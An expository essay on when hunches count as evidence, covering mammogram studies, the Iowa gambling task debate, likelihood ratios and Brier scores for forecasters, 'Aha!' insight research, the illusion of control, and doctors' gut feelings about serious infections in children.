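*Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018) reports a harder test, in which 23 readers saw old mammograms of women who later developed cancer. Nobody could find any sign of cancer in these images, even in hindsight. The test measured how often a reader would rate a random image from this group as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing would give 50%. The median reader scored 55.5%, compared with 81% for images that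 showed a current cancer.

An advantage of 5.5 points is small, but 20 of the 23 readers scored above 50%. If they had all been guessing independently, the chance of at least 20 doing so would have been 1 in 4,096. The readers weren't quite independent, since they all saw the same images, and a few odd-looking images could have raised everyone's score. Brennan and colleagues removed the two most suspicious-looking images and found that the effect remained.

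A signal can be real on average and still be a poor guide in a particular case. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists viewed the same images for half a second each on two occasions. Only 13 were consistent enough between occasions to meet the usual minimum standard for reliability, and agreement between different radiologists was poor. If a radiologist's hunch about a woman might well be different next week, much of that hunch is noise.

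### The Iowa gambling task

In the best-known experiment on hunches, reported in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues at the University of Iowa gave players $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards. Every card from decks A and B won $100, and every card from C and D won $50, but some cards also carried a loss. The losses came to $1,250 for every ten cards from A or B and $250 for every ten from C or D, so players lost $250 overall on the decks with the bigger prizes and gained $250 on the others. They didn't know the game would end after 100 cards.

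The experimenters measured how much the players' skin sweated before each choice. They stopped the game after 20 cards, and every 10 cards from then on, to ask players what they knew about it and how they felt about it. On average, players could voice a hunch about which decks were bad by about card 50, and could explain it by about card 80. But the experimenters reported that players had begun to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat before choosing from them, earlier than that. They concluded that "nonconscious biases guide behavior before conscious knowledge does".

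Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, never developed the sweating and kept choosing the bad decks, including some who had worked out which decks were bad. Damasio explained both findings with his somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that bodily reactions learned from experience mark options as good or bad and steer decisions, sometimes without the person noticing.

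The claim about hunches depends on the players having had no knowledge they could report at the time. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) suspected that the original questions were too vague to bring out such knowledge. People may not mention an idea they are still unsure of. They had 20 students play with the original questions and 20 others play with a detailed questionnaire, which asked them to rate each deck, estimate its average result, say how often it lost and how much, and pick the one deck they would choose if they had to stick to it.

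At every stop, including the first, after 20 cards, most players who got the detailed questions could name one of the two decks that had been best in their own experience. They named good decks more reliably than they chose them. Almost everyone who was choosing well could also give figures that justified the choice. Of the few exceptions, one seems to have chosen at random, and another had given a sensible reason in words, although her numbers didn't fit it.

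Measuring "good" by each player's own experience matters because the bad decks start well. Deck B pays $100 on each of its first eight cards, and its first loss, $1,250, comes on the ninth. A player who likes it 15 cards into the game may be following the evidence so far.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005). They accepted that asking people to say what they know is a weak test for hidden knowledge, but denied that this harmed their theory, which is about whether emotion assists decisions, not whether people are conscious of the facts. They pointed again to the patients who knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway. Maia and McClelland (2005) answered that those patients may just find it hard to drop a habit that was rewarded at first. In an experiment by other researchers, similar patients played about as well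 as healthy people when the cards were ordered so that the bad decks had no early advantage.

The evidence for the original timing now looks weaker. Maia and McClelland reanalysed their data and found that by card 50, where the Iowa group had placed the first hunches, at least 80% of players knew that the $50 decks were the good ones. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, combined the detailed questions with measurements of sweating. Most of their players had usable knowledge after about 40 cards, and until then sweating before a choice did not differ between good and bad decks. They add that the difference in sweating in the 1997 experiment was never statistically significant.

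Maia and McClelland themselves say this doesn't prove that the players' conscious knowledge produced their choices. Fernie and Tunney describe a study by Persaud and colleagues in which players bet money on each choice, to measure how far they knew it was a good one. More specific questions led players to bet sensibly earlier, but not to start preferring the good decks earlier. So the choices may not simply follow what people can report.

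People's skill at the game is also easy to overrate. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, found that the students drew only 59 of their 100 cards from the good decks when asked the original questions and 64 when asked the detailed ones. Many kept drawing from deck B, which loses rarely but heavily. Chiu and colleagues think that players respond mostly to how often a deck loses, and that the data support neither side of the argument.

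The Iowa task is weaker evidence than the mammogram studies that people have knowledge they can't state. It is still a useful warning that people who can't explain a good guess may only need a better question. The finding that much of a chick sexer's skill could be written on a sheet of paper fits this warning.

### How many right calls does it take?

Laboratory subjects answer hundreds of questions, but we usually have to judge a fund manager or a friend who "called it" on far fewer predictions.

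Suppose that someone predicts each month whether a share will rise or fall, and that each is equally likely. A pure guesser has a 56/1,024 chance, or 5.5%, of getting eight or more out of ten right. The chance that someone with such a record is a guesser is a different probability, which depends on how common skill is. We therefore can't conclude from the 5.5% alone that the person is 94.5% likely to be skilled.

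Suppose 10,000 callers make ten calls each. One hundred of them are skilled and are right 80% of the time, while the other 9,900 guess and are right half the time. About 68 of the skilled callers will get at least eight calls right, but so will about 541 of the guessers. Only about 11% of the callers who score that well are skilled.

We can use likelihood ratios to judge a caller's record. A hit is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as probable from a skilled caller as from a guesser, and a miss is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times as probable. We start with odds of 1 to 99 that the caller is skilled, then multiply by 1.6 for each hit and 0.4 for each miss.

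| Record | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the caller is skilled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 out of 1 | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| 5 out of 10 | 0.11 | 0.1% |
| 8 out of 10 | 6.9 | 6.5% |
| 9 out of 10 | 27 | 22% |
| 10 out of 10 | 110 | 53% |
| 32 out of 40 | 2,230 | 96% |

(The 6.5% is lower than the 11% above because it covers exactly eight hits and leaves out callers who got nine or ten.) One hit barely changes the probability that a caller has any skill, and one miss cancels two hits. Even after ten hits out of ten, that probability is still close to 50%.

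To become 95% sure, we need odds of 19 to 1, which means multiplying the starting odds by 1,881. A skilled caller typically gets four hits and a miss in five calls, which multiplies the odds by 1.6⁴ × 0.4, or about 2.6. It takes nearly eight such groups to reach 1,881, so a skilled caller typically needs about 39 calls, or over three years at one call a month.

Real skill is often weaker than this. If skilled callers are right 60% of the time, the same calculation gives about 370 calls, or 31 years of monthly predictions. In many fields, then, nobody will ever have a long enough record for us to recognise a modest skill from hits and misses alone, though the skill may still exist.

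The calculation also assumes that the calls are independent. Someone who predicts that ten oil companies will do well because the oil price will rise has effectively made one prediction. The result also depends heavily on the starting figure of 1%. For a mechanic with twenty years of experience, we might start at 50%, and eight hits out of ten would then take us to 87%.

### One call against long odds

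A hit is such weak evidence in that example because a guesser gets one half the time. Suppose one car out of 100 in a yard will fail this week, and everyone has to name it. A guesser is right 1% of the time. If a skilled judge is right half the time, a single correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 50, which makes it stronger evidence than eight straight hits at even odds. It raises the chance that the person is skilled from 1% to 34%.

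This works only if skilled people get such questions right fairly often. If even the best judge could name the car only 2% of the time, a correct answer would have a likelihood ratio of just 2, however astonishing it looked. It also matters that everyone had to name exactly one car, because in ordinary life people choose how often to make startling predictions, and someone who makes enough of them will eventually get one right.

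In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), the management researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They supported this with a mathematical model and two laboratory experiments. They also found that, in the Wall Street Journal's regular survey of economic forecasters, those who did best at predicting extreme outcomes tended to have worse records overall.

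An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Out of 100 forecasters, 80 are careful and 20 are bold, and a crash comes in one year out of 20. The careful forecasters rarely raise false alarms but miss most crashes. They predict a crash in 10% of the years when one is coming and in 0.5% of the others. The bold ones predict a crash in half of all years, whatever the evidence. When a crash comes, 8 careful forecasters and 10 bold ones have predicted it on average. So more than half of the forecasters who predicted it are bold, although only a fifth of all forecasters are. Over 20 years, a careful forecaster is wrong in about one year and a bold one in about ten.

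The careful forecasters' warnings are still far more informative, because these forecasters are 20 times as likely to predict a crash when one is coming as when it isn't. The bold forecasters are equally likely to predict a crash in either case, so their likelihood ratio is 1. To see this difference, we need to know how often each person predicted crashes that never came, as well as how many hits they had.

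### Choosing the winners afterwards

If 1,024 people each make ten calls by tossing a coin, we should expect one of them to get all ten right. With only 100 people, the chance that at least one gets eight or more right is still above 99%. A guesser picked before the calls has only a 5.5% chance of doing that well, but that figure doesn't apply to someone picked afterward for having the best record in the crowd.

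Hiding calls weakens the evidence even more than searching through callers. Suppose someone makes 20 calls and shows us only ten that came true. Nearly all skilled callers could do this, but so could 59% of guessers, who need only ten hits out of 20. The likelihood ratio of those ten hits is therefore about 1.7. If the same person had announced ten calls beforehand and got them all right, we would also see ten correct predictions, but the ratio would be 110.

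The solution is to test the winners again. The 609 callers out of 10,000 who got at least eight right will average about 5.3 on their next ten calls, because most of them were guessers who got lucky. This is regression to the mean, the effect behind Shanks's worry about answers that people mark as guesses. Whenever we select people or answers by a score that is partly luck, we should expect the luck not to carry over.

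Brennan and colleagues averaged the ratings of two radiologists and found that together they could tell the old, apparently clean mammograms from normal ones 71% of the time, far above the median of 55.5%. But these two readers had scored highest on those same images, so 71% is probably too high as an estimate of how they would do on new ones. Brennan and colleagues used the pair to check that the result didn't depend on a handful of pictures, which is reasonable.

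### Scoring a whole record

Counting hits gives a call made at 51% the same weight as one made at 99%. If people state their credences, one way to use them is to check calibration, but this takes many claims. Even a perfectly calibrated person who makes ten claims at 0.7 will often see only five or six come true, or as many as nine. Good calibration is also not enough, as the coin-tosser's answer of 0.2 for every car showed.

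In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score that also rewards telling cases apart. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the credence in each claim and its outcome, which is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. A credence of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the claim comes true and 0.81 if it doesn't.

We can score the three buyers on their 100 cars. Suppose the mechanic has studied her own record and assigns a 0.67 probability of breakdown to the cars she expects to break down and 0.05 to the rest. The novice assigns 0.95 and 0.05, and the coin-tosser ignores his coin.

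| Judge | Credences in a breakdown | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 0.67 for 24 cars, 0.05 for 76 | 0.09 |
| Coin-tosser | 0.20 for all 100 | 0.16 |
| Someone who always says "fifty-fifty" | 0.50 for all 100 | 0.25 |
| Novice | 0.95 for 60 cars, 0.05 for 40 | 0.51 |

Anyone who knew only that 20 cars in 100 break down could match the coin-tosser's 0.16. The mechanic improves on it by 0.07 because she can tell which cars are more likely to break down. The novice can't, and he loses a further 0.35 through bad calibration, so he would have done much better by admitting that he had no idea.

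Squaring the errors has another advantage, which is that it pays to be honest. If your credence is *p* and you state *f*, your expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

You can't change the second term on the right, and the first is smallest when *f* equals *p*. When the mechanic condemns a car, her expected loss is 0.22 if she says 0.67 and 0.33 if she exaggerates and says 1. A score that only counted hits would give her no reason to mention her doubts.

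The bold forecasters also score badly. If every forecaster states 1 for a crash they predict and 0 otherwise, the careful ones average about 0.05 and the bold ones 0.5, so one famous success can't make up for a series of false alarms. But a forecaster who never predicted a crash would also score 0.05. When crashes are rare, the score barely distinguishes a careful forecaster from one who never looks at the evidence, so someone who would be ruined by a missed crash needs to count misses and false alarms separately.

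Brier scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions. A forecaster in a desert can score close to 0, the best possible score, by saying every day that it won't rain, while a more skilled forecaster in Scotland will do worse. To judge a score, we should compare it with what a person with no special knowledge would have got on the same questions.

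## Does feeling certain show that a leap is right?

Someone who has just had an idea usually has no record of similar ideas to consult, but may feel strongly that this one is right. The feeling is evidence if it comes more often with right answers than with wrong ones. Peirce and Jastrow's confidence was evidence in this sense, since they were right far more often when they felt sure, but the novice's certainty about cars was not. Much of the research on this question concerns one kind of certainty, the sudden "Aha!" of having solved a problem.

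### How often an "Aha!" is right

Famous discoveries are a poor guide here, because people retell the flashes of insight that worked and forget the others. Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016), in *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*, counted both the right and the wrong ones. They gave people four kinds of puzzle, with 15 or 16 seconds for each puzzle. In one kind, people saw three words, such as "crab", "pine" and "sauce", and had to find a word that goes with all of them ("apple"). In another, they had to name the object in a broken-up picture. After each answer, people said whether it had come to them suddenly or they had worked it out in steps.

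The sudden answers were right more often, and Otto reports the margins in *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They’re Probably Right*. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* later found the same pattern in more than 400 people who solved three kinds of word puzzle. The last column shows how many times higher the odds of being right were for a sudden answer.

| Puzzles | Right when sudden | Right when worked out | Odds better by a factor of about |
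|---|---|---|---|
| Words, 2016 | 94% | 78% | 4 |
| Pictures, 2016 | 78% | 42% | 5 |
| Words, later study, first kind | 63% | 38% | 3 |
| Words, later study, second kind | 38% | 19% | 3 |
| Words, later study, third kind | 63% | 34% | 3 |

In the fourth row, an "Aha!" improved the odds about as much as in the rows on either side, yet most of the sudden answers were wrong, because the puzzles were harder.

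Part of the gap probably comes from bad guesses by the people working in steps. Salvi and colleagues suggest that an insight reaches awareness complete or not at all, so someone waiting for one has nothing to offer when time runs out, while someone working in steps has a half-finished answer and may give it. Consistent with this, 34% of answers to the word puzzles in the last five seconds were wrong, compared with 10% of earlier ones, and most of the late mistakes came from people working in steps. So these experiments compare insight with hurried analysis, and careful analysis might well do better.

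People may also call an answer an "Aha!" because they have already seen that it is right. Once "apple" comes to mind, it takes only a moment to see that it fits all three words. *The Eureka Heuristic* (Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen, 2018) describes an experiment that partly addresses this problem. People squeezed a grip meter as soon as they felt an insight coming, before they had time to reflect. Those answers were still more likely to be right, and more so when the feeling was stronger. But I expect it is hard to rule out a very quick check on puzzles like these.

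The "Aha!" feeling doesn't seem to track a special way of solving problems. Wiley and Miller (2026), in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, gave 377 students four puzzles, such as correcting a false sum by moving one matchstick. Most people start these puzzles the wrong way and have to rethink. If the feeling came from rethinking, it should have been strongest in people who started the wrong way and recovered, but it was strongest in those whose first move was right.

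### A match with what the solver already knows

Laukkonen and colleagues propose that people use the feeling as a shortcut for judging their own ideas. On their account, a person first builds up knowledge of a subject, then unconsciously combines pieces of it until a possible solution appears. The better the solution fits what the person already knows and believes, the stronger the "Aha!". The person takes a strong "Aha!" as a sign of a good idea, which saves them from reviewing a mass of half-remembered experience, much of which they could not put into words.

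Some evidence supports the part about processing outside awareness. In *Where Does Eureka Come From*, people received hints that they could not report afterwards. When the hint pointed to the right solution, their odds of describing a correct answer as an insight were nearly twice as high as without a hint. So the feeling can reflect tacit evidence, as the mechanic's dislike of a noise does.

If this account is right, the feeling is only as reliable as the knowledge behind it. The mathematician Yitang Zhang said of his 2012 breakthrough on prime numbers that he "immediately knew that it would work", and several months of checking confirmed that it did. He had spent decades learning what such a solution would have to fit. But suppose our mechanic learned her trade on engines in which a certain whine means a failing pump, then hears it in a model that always whines. A failing pump fits everything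 she knows, so the diagnosis should feel just as right, but it is wrong. Laukkonen and colleagues use the term "insight fallacy" for concluding that an idea is true solely because it came with an "Aha!".

Another explanation is that the feeling comes from unexpected ease. Moroshkina, Pavliuchik and colleagues (2024), in *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty*, had 160 people rate the difficulty of picture-and-word puzzles at first sight and again once they knew the answer. The more a puzzle's difficulty seemed to drop, the stronger the "Aha!". The right answer often does make a puzzle seem easier, so ease is a reasonable clue. But ease can also come from things unrelated to whether an answer is right, such as timing. In one experiment that Laukkonen and colleagues cite, people saw an anagram followed by a proposed solution, and were more likely to judge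 the solution correct if it appeared after 50 milliseconds than after 150.

The two explanations are compatible, though Laukkonen and colleagues doubt that ease could account for the most intense cases, such as Andrew Wiles's tears when he recalled completing his proof of Fermat's last theorem. People can also have the feeling without solving a problem. Chandolia, Kidd and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Aha! Moments in Problem Solving and Generative Ideation*, found that 64 students reported "Aha!" moments just as strong when listing fruits or green things as when solving word puzzles.

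### Producing false insights on purpose

Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, tried to make people feel an "Aha!" for wrong answers. They showed 150 students a list of related words, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", and then gave them four anagrams. In one, they arranged the letters of "endanger" to look like "gardener", which has the same letters except for a second R in place of the second N.

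Students gave a wrong answer with an "Aha!" on 37% of the traps, compared with 7% to 9% of the other anagrams. They solved only 27% of the traps correctly in one version of the experiment and 4% in the other, so even if every correct solution came with an "Aha!", more than half of the "Aha!" moments on the traps were false. Answers that come with an "Aha!" can be right 94% of the time on one set of puzzles and wrong most of the time on another, if the second set is designed so that the wrong answer fits what is on people's minds.

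On average, the students rated their false insights 5.81 out of 10 for intensity and their correct ones 6.12. Such a small difference would be of little use to someone trying to judge a single idea. *Gestalt’s Perspective on Insight* (Vitello and Salvi, 2023) reports that people's pupils tend to widen about a fifth of a second before they report an insight, whether or not the answer is right.

### Feeling sure of the wrong thing

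A correct "Aha!" about one thing can also make people trust something else. In *The Aha! Glow* (McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026), people judged whether claims were true. Some claims had a scrambled key word that people had to unscramble first, as in "iliuthm is the lightest of metals". People gave higher truth ratings to claims whose anagram they had solved than to claims printed normally, and the effect was strongest when the anagram had given them an "Aha!".

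Solving an anagram gives people no evidence about metals. The ratings rose for false claims as well as true ones, which greater knowledge of chemistry among people who can unscramble "lithium" would not explain. People seem to have felt sure, correctly, that the word was "lithium", and to have transferred some of that certainty to the sentence containing it.

People seem to make the same mistake about memory. In experiments by Dougal and Schooler (2007), people studied 60 words, then solved anagrams and said whether each solution had been on the list. They were more likely to say yes to words they had just unscrambled than to words they had failed to unscramble. A delay between the anagram and the memory question weakened the effect, as one would expect if people were mistaking a short-lived feeling of discovery for a memory.

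### Writers' and physicists' ideas, six months later

Unlike puzzles, many real ideas have no answer that experimenters can check. McGuinness and colleagues reanalysed a diary study of 53 professional writers and 45 physicists. Every evening for two weeks, each person reported their most creative idea of the day, if they had one. They said whether it had felt like an "Aha!" and rated its creativity from 1 to 7. Six months later, they rated the same ideas again.

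| Ideas | First rating | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, "Aha!" | 5.07 | 4.59 |
| Writers, other | 3.95 | 4.33 |
| Physicists, "Aha!" | 3.98 | 4.45 |
| Physicists, other | 3.16 | 3.80 |

At first, the writers rated their "Aha!" ideas 1.12 points above their other ideas, but after six months the gap was 0.26. The physicists' gap shrank less, from 0.82 to 0.65. McGuinness and colleagues call the writers' early enthusiasm an "Aha! glow". They suggest that writers rely more on the feeling because, unlike physicists, they have no established results to test an idea against on the day they have it.

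In all these results, people rated how creative their own ideas were, not whether they were correct. Nobody checked whether the physicists' ideas were any good. Ratings of the physicists' other ideas also rose, by slightly more than ratings of their "Aha!" ideas, so the rise is weak evidence about insight in particular. A writer in a good mood one evening might both report an "Aha!" and rate the idea highly, and the rating would then drop once the mood had passed, even if the "Aha!" had no influence on it. The two groups also differed in other ways; for instance, the writers were about 15 years older on average.

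A second experiment avoids several of these problems by giving both kinds of task to the same 100 people. They solved three-word puzzles like the "apple" one and thought of unusual uses for a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box. After each answer, they rated the strength of any insight from 0 to 10. Two judges who didn't see these ratings scored the unusual uses for creativity.

McGuinness and colleagues then calculated each person's rank correlation between insight and quality, which measures how closely two orderings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no tendency to agree. It averaged 0.59 for the word puzzles and 0.16 for the unusual uses. When people felt one insight five points more strongly than another of their own, they rated the idea about 1.35 points more creative on a five-point scale, but the judges rated it only about 0.4 points higher. The feeling was some evidence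 that an idea was good, but people gave it more than three times the weight it deserved.

### Confidence and the common answer

Confidence can mislead even without an "Aha!" moment. The psychologist Asher Koriat asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, and found that they were more confident when they chose the answer that most people would give. On most questions the majority is right, so confident people tend to be right too. But on questions that most people get wrong, those who give the wrong answer are on average more confident than those who give the right one.

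Koriat's explanation is that people answer such a question by recalling a few considerations from a stock they largely share with others. They choose the answer that most of these considerations support, and feel more confident the more the considerations agree. For example, suppose people who have never learned the capital of Australia are asked whether it is Sydney or Canberra. Suppose also that 70% of the considerations they might recall support Sydney, because it is much more famous, and that each person recalls three independently.

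Out of 1,000 people, we should expect 784 to answer Sydney. For 343 of them, or 44%, all three considerations will agree. Only 216 will answer Canberra, and all three will agree for just 27 of these, or 12.5%. More people therefore choose the wrong answer, and they tend to be surer of it. If we ask instead which of the two cities is larger, and the same considerations come to mind, the numbers are identical, but the confident majority is right. People can't tell from the feeling of certainty which kind of question they are facing. Asking friends won't help much either, since they draw on the same stock of considerations.

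### Forty-eight journal editors

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) provide evidence on whether specialists know when they are guessing. Their paper, *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, is mainly about AI models, but they also tested 48 editors and editorial board members of leading management journals. Each read eight short descriptions of research ideas, taken from published articles but without the methods, results or authors' names. They placed each idea in one of four quality levels and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Gong and colleagues counted a judgement as correct if it matched the standing of the journal that had published the article.

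The editors were right 36.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Their confidence averaged 3.58 when they were right and 3.46 when they were wrong. The rank correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.056, too small to distinguish from zero with 384 judgements. Familiarity with the topic was no more closely correlated with correctness, at 0.013.

An editor counted as "correct" only for picking the level of journal that had published the idea. A good idea may end up in a minor journal because the data were weak, and an editor who confidently admired it would count as wrong. An editor who was off by one level scored no better than one who was off by three. This scoring could hide some real self-knowledge. Still, the editors' confidence was nearly useless as a guide to where an idea had been published, even though their judgements were somewhat better than chance. This is the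 reverse of the lucky guesser who feels sure, and it resembles the pattern psychologists look for when they test for unconscious knowledge. Whether experts can learn to do better depends largely on the feedback they get, and editors seldom find out what became of a rejected paper.

### Lottery tickets and lucky boxes

Games of chance provide a stricter test, because nobody can have tacit evidence about a fair draw. In *The Illusion of Control* (1975), Ellen Langer argued that people feel too sure of winning when a game of chance resembles a game of skill, for instance because they make a choice or face a nervous opponent. In one experiment, some people chose their own lottery ticket and others were given one. When she offered to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average and the others for $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

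People may ask a high price for a ticket for reasons other than confidence that it will win. The tickets showed football players, and people who chose may have liked theirs more. They may also have dreaded the regret of selling a winner they had picked. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control*, raised both possibilities and ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people to measure confidence more directly. In the first, people either chose three numbers from one to six or had a computer choose for them. Those who chose rated their chance of winning 5.49 out of 9, and the others rated theirs 5.45. In another, both groups bet an average of 21 cents out of 50 on their number. Choosing did raise people's confidence when it actually improved their chances, so the questions could detect an effect.

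Klusowski and colleagues also explain how choice can seem to create an illusion when it doesn't. Suppose that 30 people out of 100 already believe that the middle one of three tickets is lucky. If they can choose, all 30 take it and feel good about their chances. If someone hands out the tickets at random, only about 10 of those 30 get it. On average, people who choose will be more confident than people who don't, but only because choosing let some of them act on a belief they already had.

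Such beliefs are surprisingly common. Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition*, told 3,064 people that a computer had put a $1 prize in one of three boxes at random and that each box had an equal chance. About 22% still gave the boxes unequal chances. The figure was almost the same whether people had chosen a box, been given one or did not have one yet. Unequal answers were more common among people who agreed with statements such as "horoscopes are right too often for it to be a coincidence" and among people with more symptoms of problem gambling. Having gambled in the past year made no clear difference.

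These results are strong evidence against the idea that choosing a ticket makes people feel luckier, but other parts of the illusion of control may still hold. In one of the original experiments, some people learned their lottery numbers gradually over several days and others learned them all at once. When offered a ticket in a different lottery with obviously better odds, 64% of the first group kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the second. Klusowski and colleagues tested the effect of choice but did not test this kind of involvement.

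Winning the first few bets also seems to make some gamblers feel skilled. In another 1975 study, Langer and Jane Roth had people predict coin tosses, and those who got more of their wins at the start thought they were better at predicting. *Outcome sequences and illusion of control* (Eben, Chen and colleagues, 2022) repeated the study online. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, a record of attempts to replicate the 1975 study, lists this one as a success, with a smaller effect than expected.

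That feeling can't help anyone pick the winning box, however strong it is. A random draw places the prize regardless of what anyone feels, so the feeling has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, like the coin-tosser's prediction about the car.

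## How should a hunch change a probability?

For a Bayesian, a particular person's having a hunch about a particular case is an observation, like a thermometer reading. A listener should multiply the odds of the claim by the hunch's likelihood ratio, as with the mechanic's prediction about the car.

The person who has the hunch should do the same sum. She is treating its likelihood ratio as 1 if she ignores the feeling because she can't justify it, and as enormous if she simply believes what it suggests. Without records, she has to estimate how often she would feel this way if something were wrong, and how often if nothing were. People easily forget the second figure. A nervous flyer who feels that the plane will crash would certainly feel it on a doomed flight, but he feels it on every other flight too, so his ratio is about 1.

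### Gut feelings about sick children

Family doctors see many children with infections, very few of whom are in danger. Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, studied 3,890 such children in Flanders. At the end of each consultation, the doctor recorded whether the illness seemed serious from the history and examination and, separately, any gut feeling that something was wrong, "even if the clinician was unsure why". The researchers later checked which children had gone into hospital with a serious infection, such as pneumonia.

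The doctors judged 3,369 of the children not to be seriously ill, and six of these turned out to have a serious infection.

| | Serious infection | No serious infection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gut feeling | 2 | 44 | 46 |
| No gut feeling | 4 | 3,319 | 3,323 |
| Total | 6 | 3,363 | 3,369 |

The doctors had a gut feeling about 2 of the 6 children with a serious infection (33%) and 44 of the 3,363 without one (1.3%). Dividing the first share by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 25.5. The prior odds were 6 to 3,363, or 0.18% as a probability. Multiplying the prior odds by 25.5 gives odds of 1 to 22, or a posterior probability of 4.3%. The absence of a gut feeling lowered the probability only from 0.18% to 0.12%, because the doctors had no gut feeling about four of the six children with a serious infection.

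A ratio of 25.5 is very high for a medical sign. *Signs and symptoms of serious illness in adults with acute abdominal pain* (Tans, Struyf and colleagues, 2024) counted a sign as a "red flag" if its ratio was at least 5, and most of the 79 signs it reviewed had lower ratios. But the prior was so low that a doctor who concluded from her gut feeling that a child had a serious infection would have been wrong 22 times out of 23.

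Whether a 4.3% chance justifies sending a child to hospital depends on how much harm an unnecessary referral would do compared with a missed serious illness. Van den Bruel and colleagues say that a gut feeling about a child should always lead to a full examination, advice from a more experienced doctor and careful instructions to the parents about what to watch for. They don't recommend that inexperienced doctors refer every such child.

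The figure of 25.5 rests on two sick children who worried the doctor. The ratio would have been about 13 if only one had, and about 38 if a third had. The 95% confidence interval is 7.9 to 82, which corresponds to a posterior probability between 1.4% and 13%. The researchers also counted "unsure" as a gut feeling, and a stricter definition might have given a different ratio.

### Larger studies and smaller ratios

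In *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018) followed 8,394 children in England who saw a family doctor or nurse about a cough and respiratory infection. The clinicians had a gut feeling that something was wrong with 1,706 of the children, and 30 of these (1.8%) went into hospital within 30 days, compared with 48 (0.7%) of the 6,671 about whom they had no such feeling. That gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.9.

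Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019), in *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, studied 162 children with fever at a hospital emergency department in Latvia. The doctors had a gut feeling about 23 of the 46 children who had a serious bacterial infection and 19 of the 116 who didn't. A gut feeling therefore raised the probability of a serious bacterial infection from 28% to 55%, with a likelihood ratio of 3.1 (interval 1.9 to 5.1).

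Urbane and colleagues nevertheless concluded that gut feeling was "not significantly predictive". Chance doesn't easily explain their result, since the interval excludes 1 and their own test gave a p-value below 0.001, so they probably meant that the ratio was too small to be useful. They state no threshold, but they describe the ratio for fully qualified paediatricians as "nearly 5", and 5 is the threshold Tans and colleagues use for a red flag. A fixed threshold is a poor guide here because it ignores the prior. A ratio of 3.1 left the Latvian doctors with a better than even chance of being right, while a ratio of 25.5 left the Belgian doctors with a 4.3% chance.

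The Latvian doctors also recorded the opposite feeling, that the child had a mild illness that would pass. They had this feeling about 46 children, two of whom had a serious infection. It lowered the probability of a serious infection from 28% to about 4%, so it was more informative than the feeling of alarm.

Newer studies of adults give ratios closer to the Latvian figure than the Belgian one. Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value of General Practitioners’ Gut Feelings*, asked 155 Spanish family doctors about patients who came with a new problem. When a doctor felt alarm, 12% of patients had a diagnosis of cancer or another serious disease within two months, compared with 4.6% of all patients. Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the role of GPs’ gut feelings in diagnosing cancer*,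 combined four studies and found that the odds of cancer were about four times as high when a doctor had a gut feeling as when the doctor had none, though the size of the difference varied a good deal between studies.

| Study | Alarm when the outcome occurred | Alarm when it didn't | Likelihood ratio | Probability before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, children | 33% | 1.3% | 25.5 | 0.18% → 4.3% |
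| England, children | 38% | 20% | 1.9 | 0.9% → 1.8% |
| Latvia, children | 50% | 16% | 3.1 | 28% → 55% |
| Spain, adults | 59% | 21% | 2.8 | 4.6% → 12% |

The Belgian doctors' gut feelings caught the smallest share of the patients in danger, but their ratio is so high because they hardly ever had the feeling about a child who was going to be fine. Anyone who feels alarm in 20% of harmless cases can't have a ratio above 5, even if she catches every dangerous one, because 100% divided by 20% is 5. So the first thing to ask about a person's hunches is how often they have them.

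Turnbull and colleagues suspect that many of the English clinicians reported a gut feeling whenever a child seemed quite ill, which may explain why they reported so many. The Belgian figure covers only alarm that went against the doctor's own assessment. But even among the 242 children whom the English clinicians had rated as only mildly ill, Turnbull and colleagues found no clear link between gut feelings and hospital admission. The two studies also measured different outcomes. The English study counted any admission for a respiratory infection, including croup and wheezing caused by a virus, and a doctor might sense pneumonia without being able to foresee croup.

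### Counting the same sign twice

Turnbull and colleagues also found that the gut feeling added little to what the clinicians had already written down. To see why this matters, suppose 100 of 10,000 coughing children will need hospital treatment. Half of those 100 wheeze, and so do 10% of the other 9,900. A wheeze then has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises the probability of needing hospital treatment from 1% to 4.8%, since 50 of the 1,040 wheezing children will need it.

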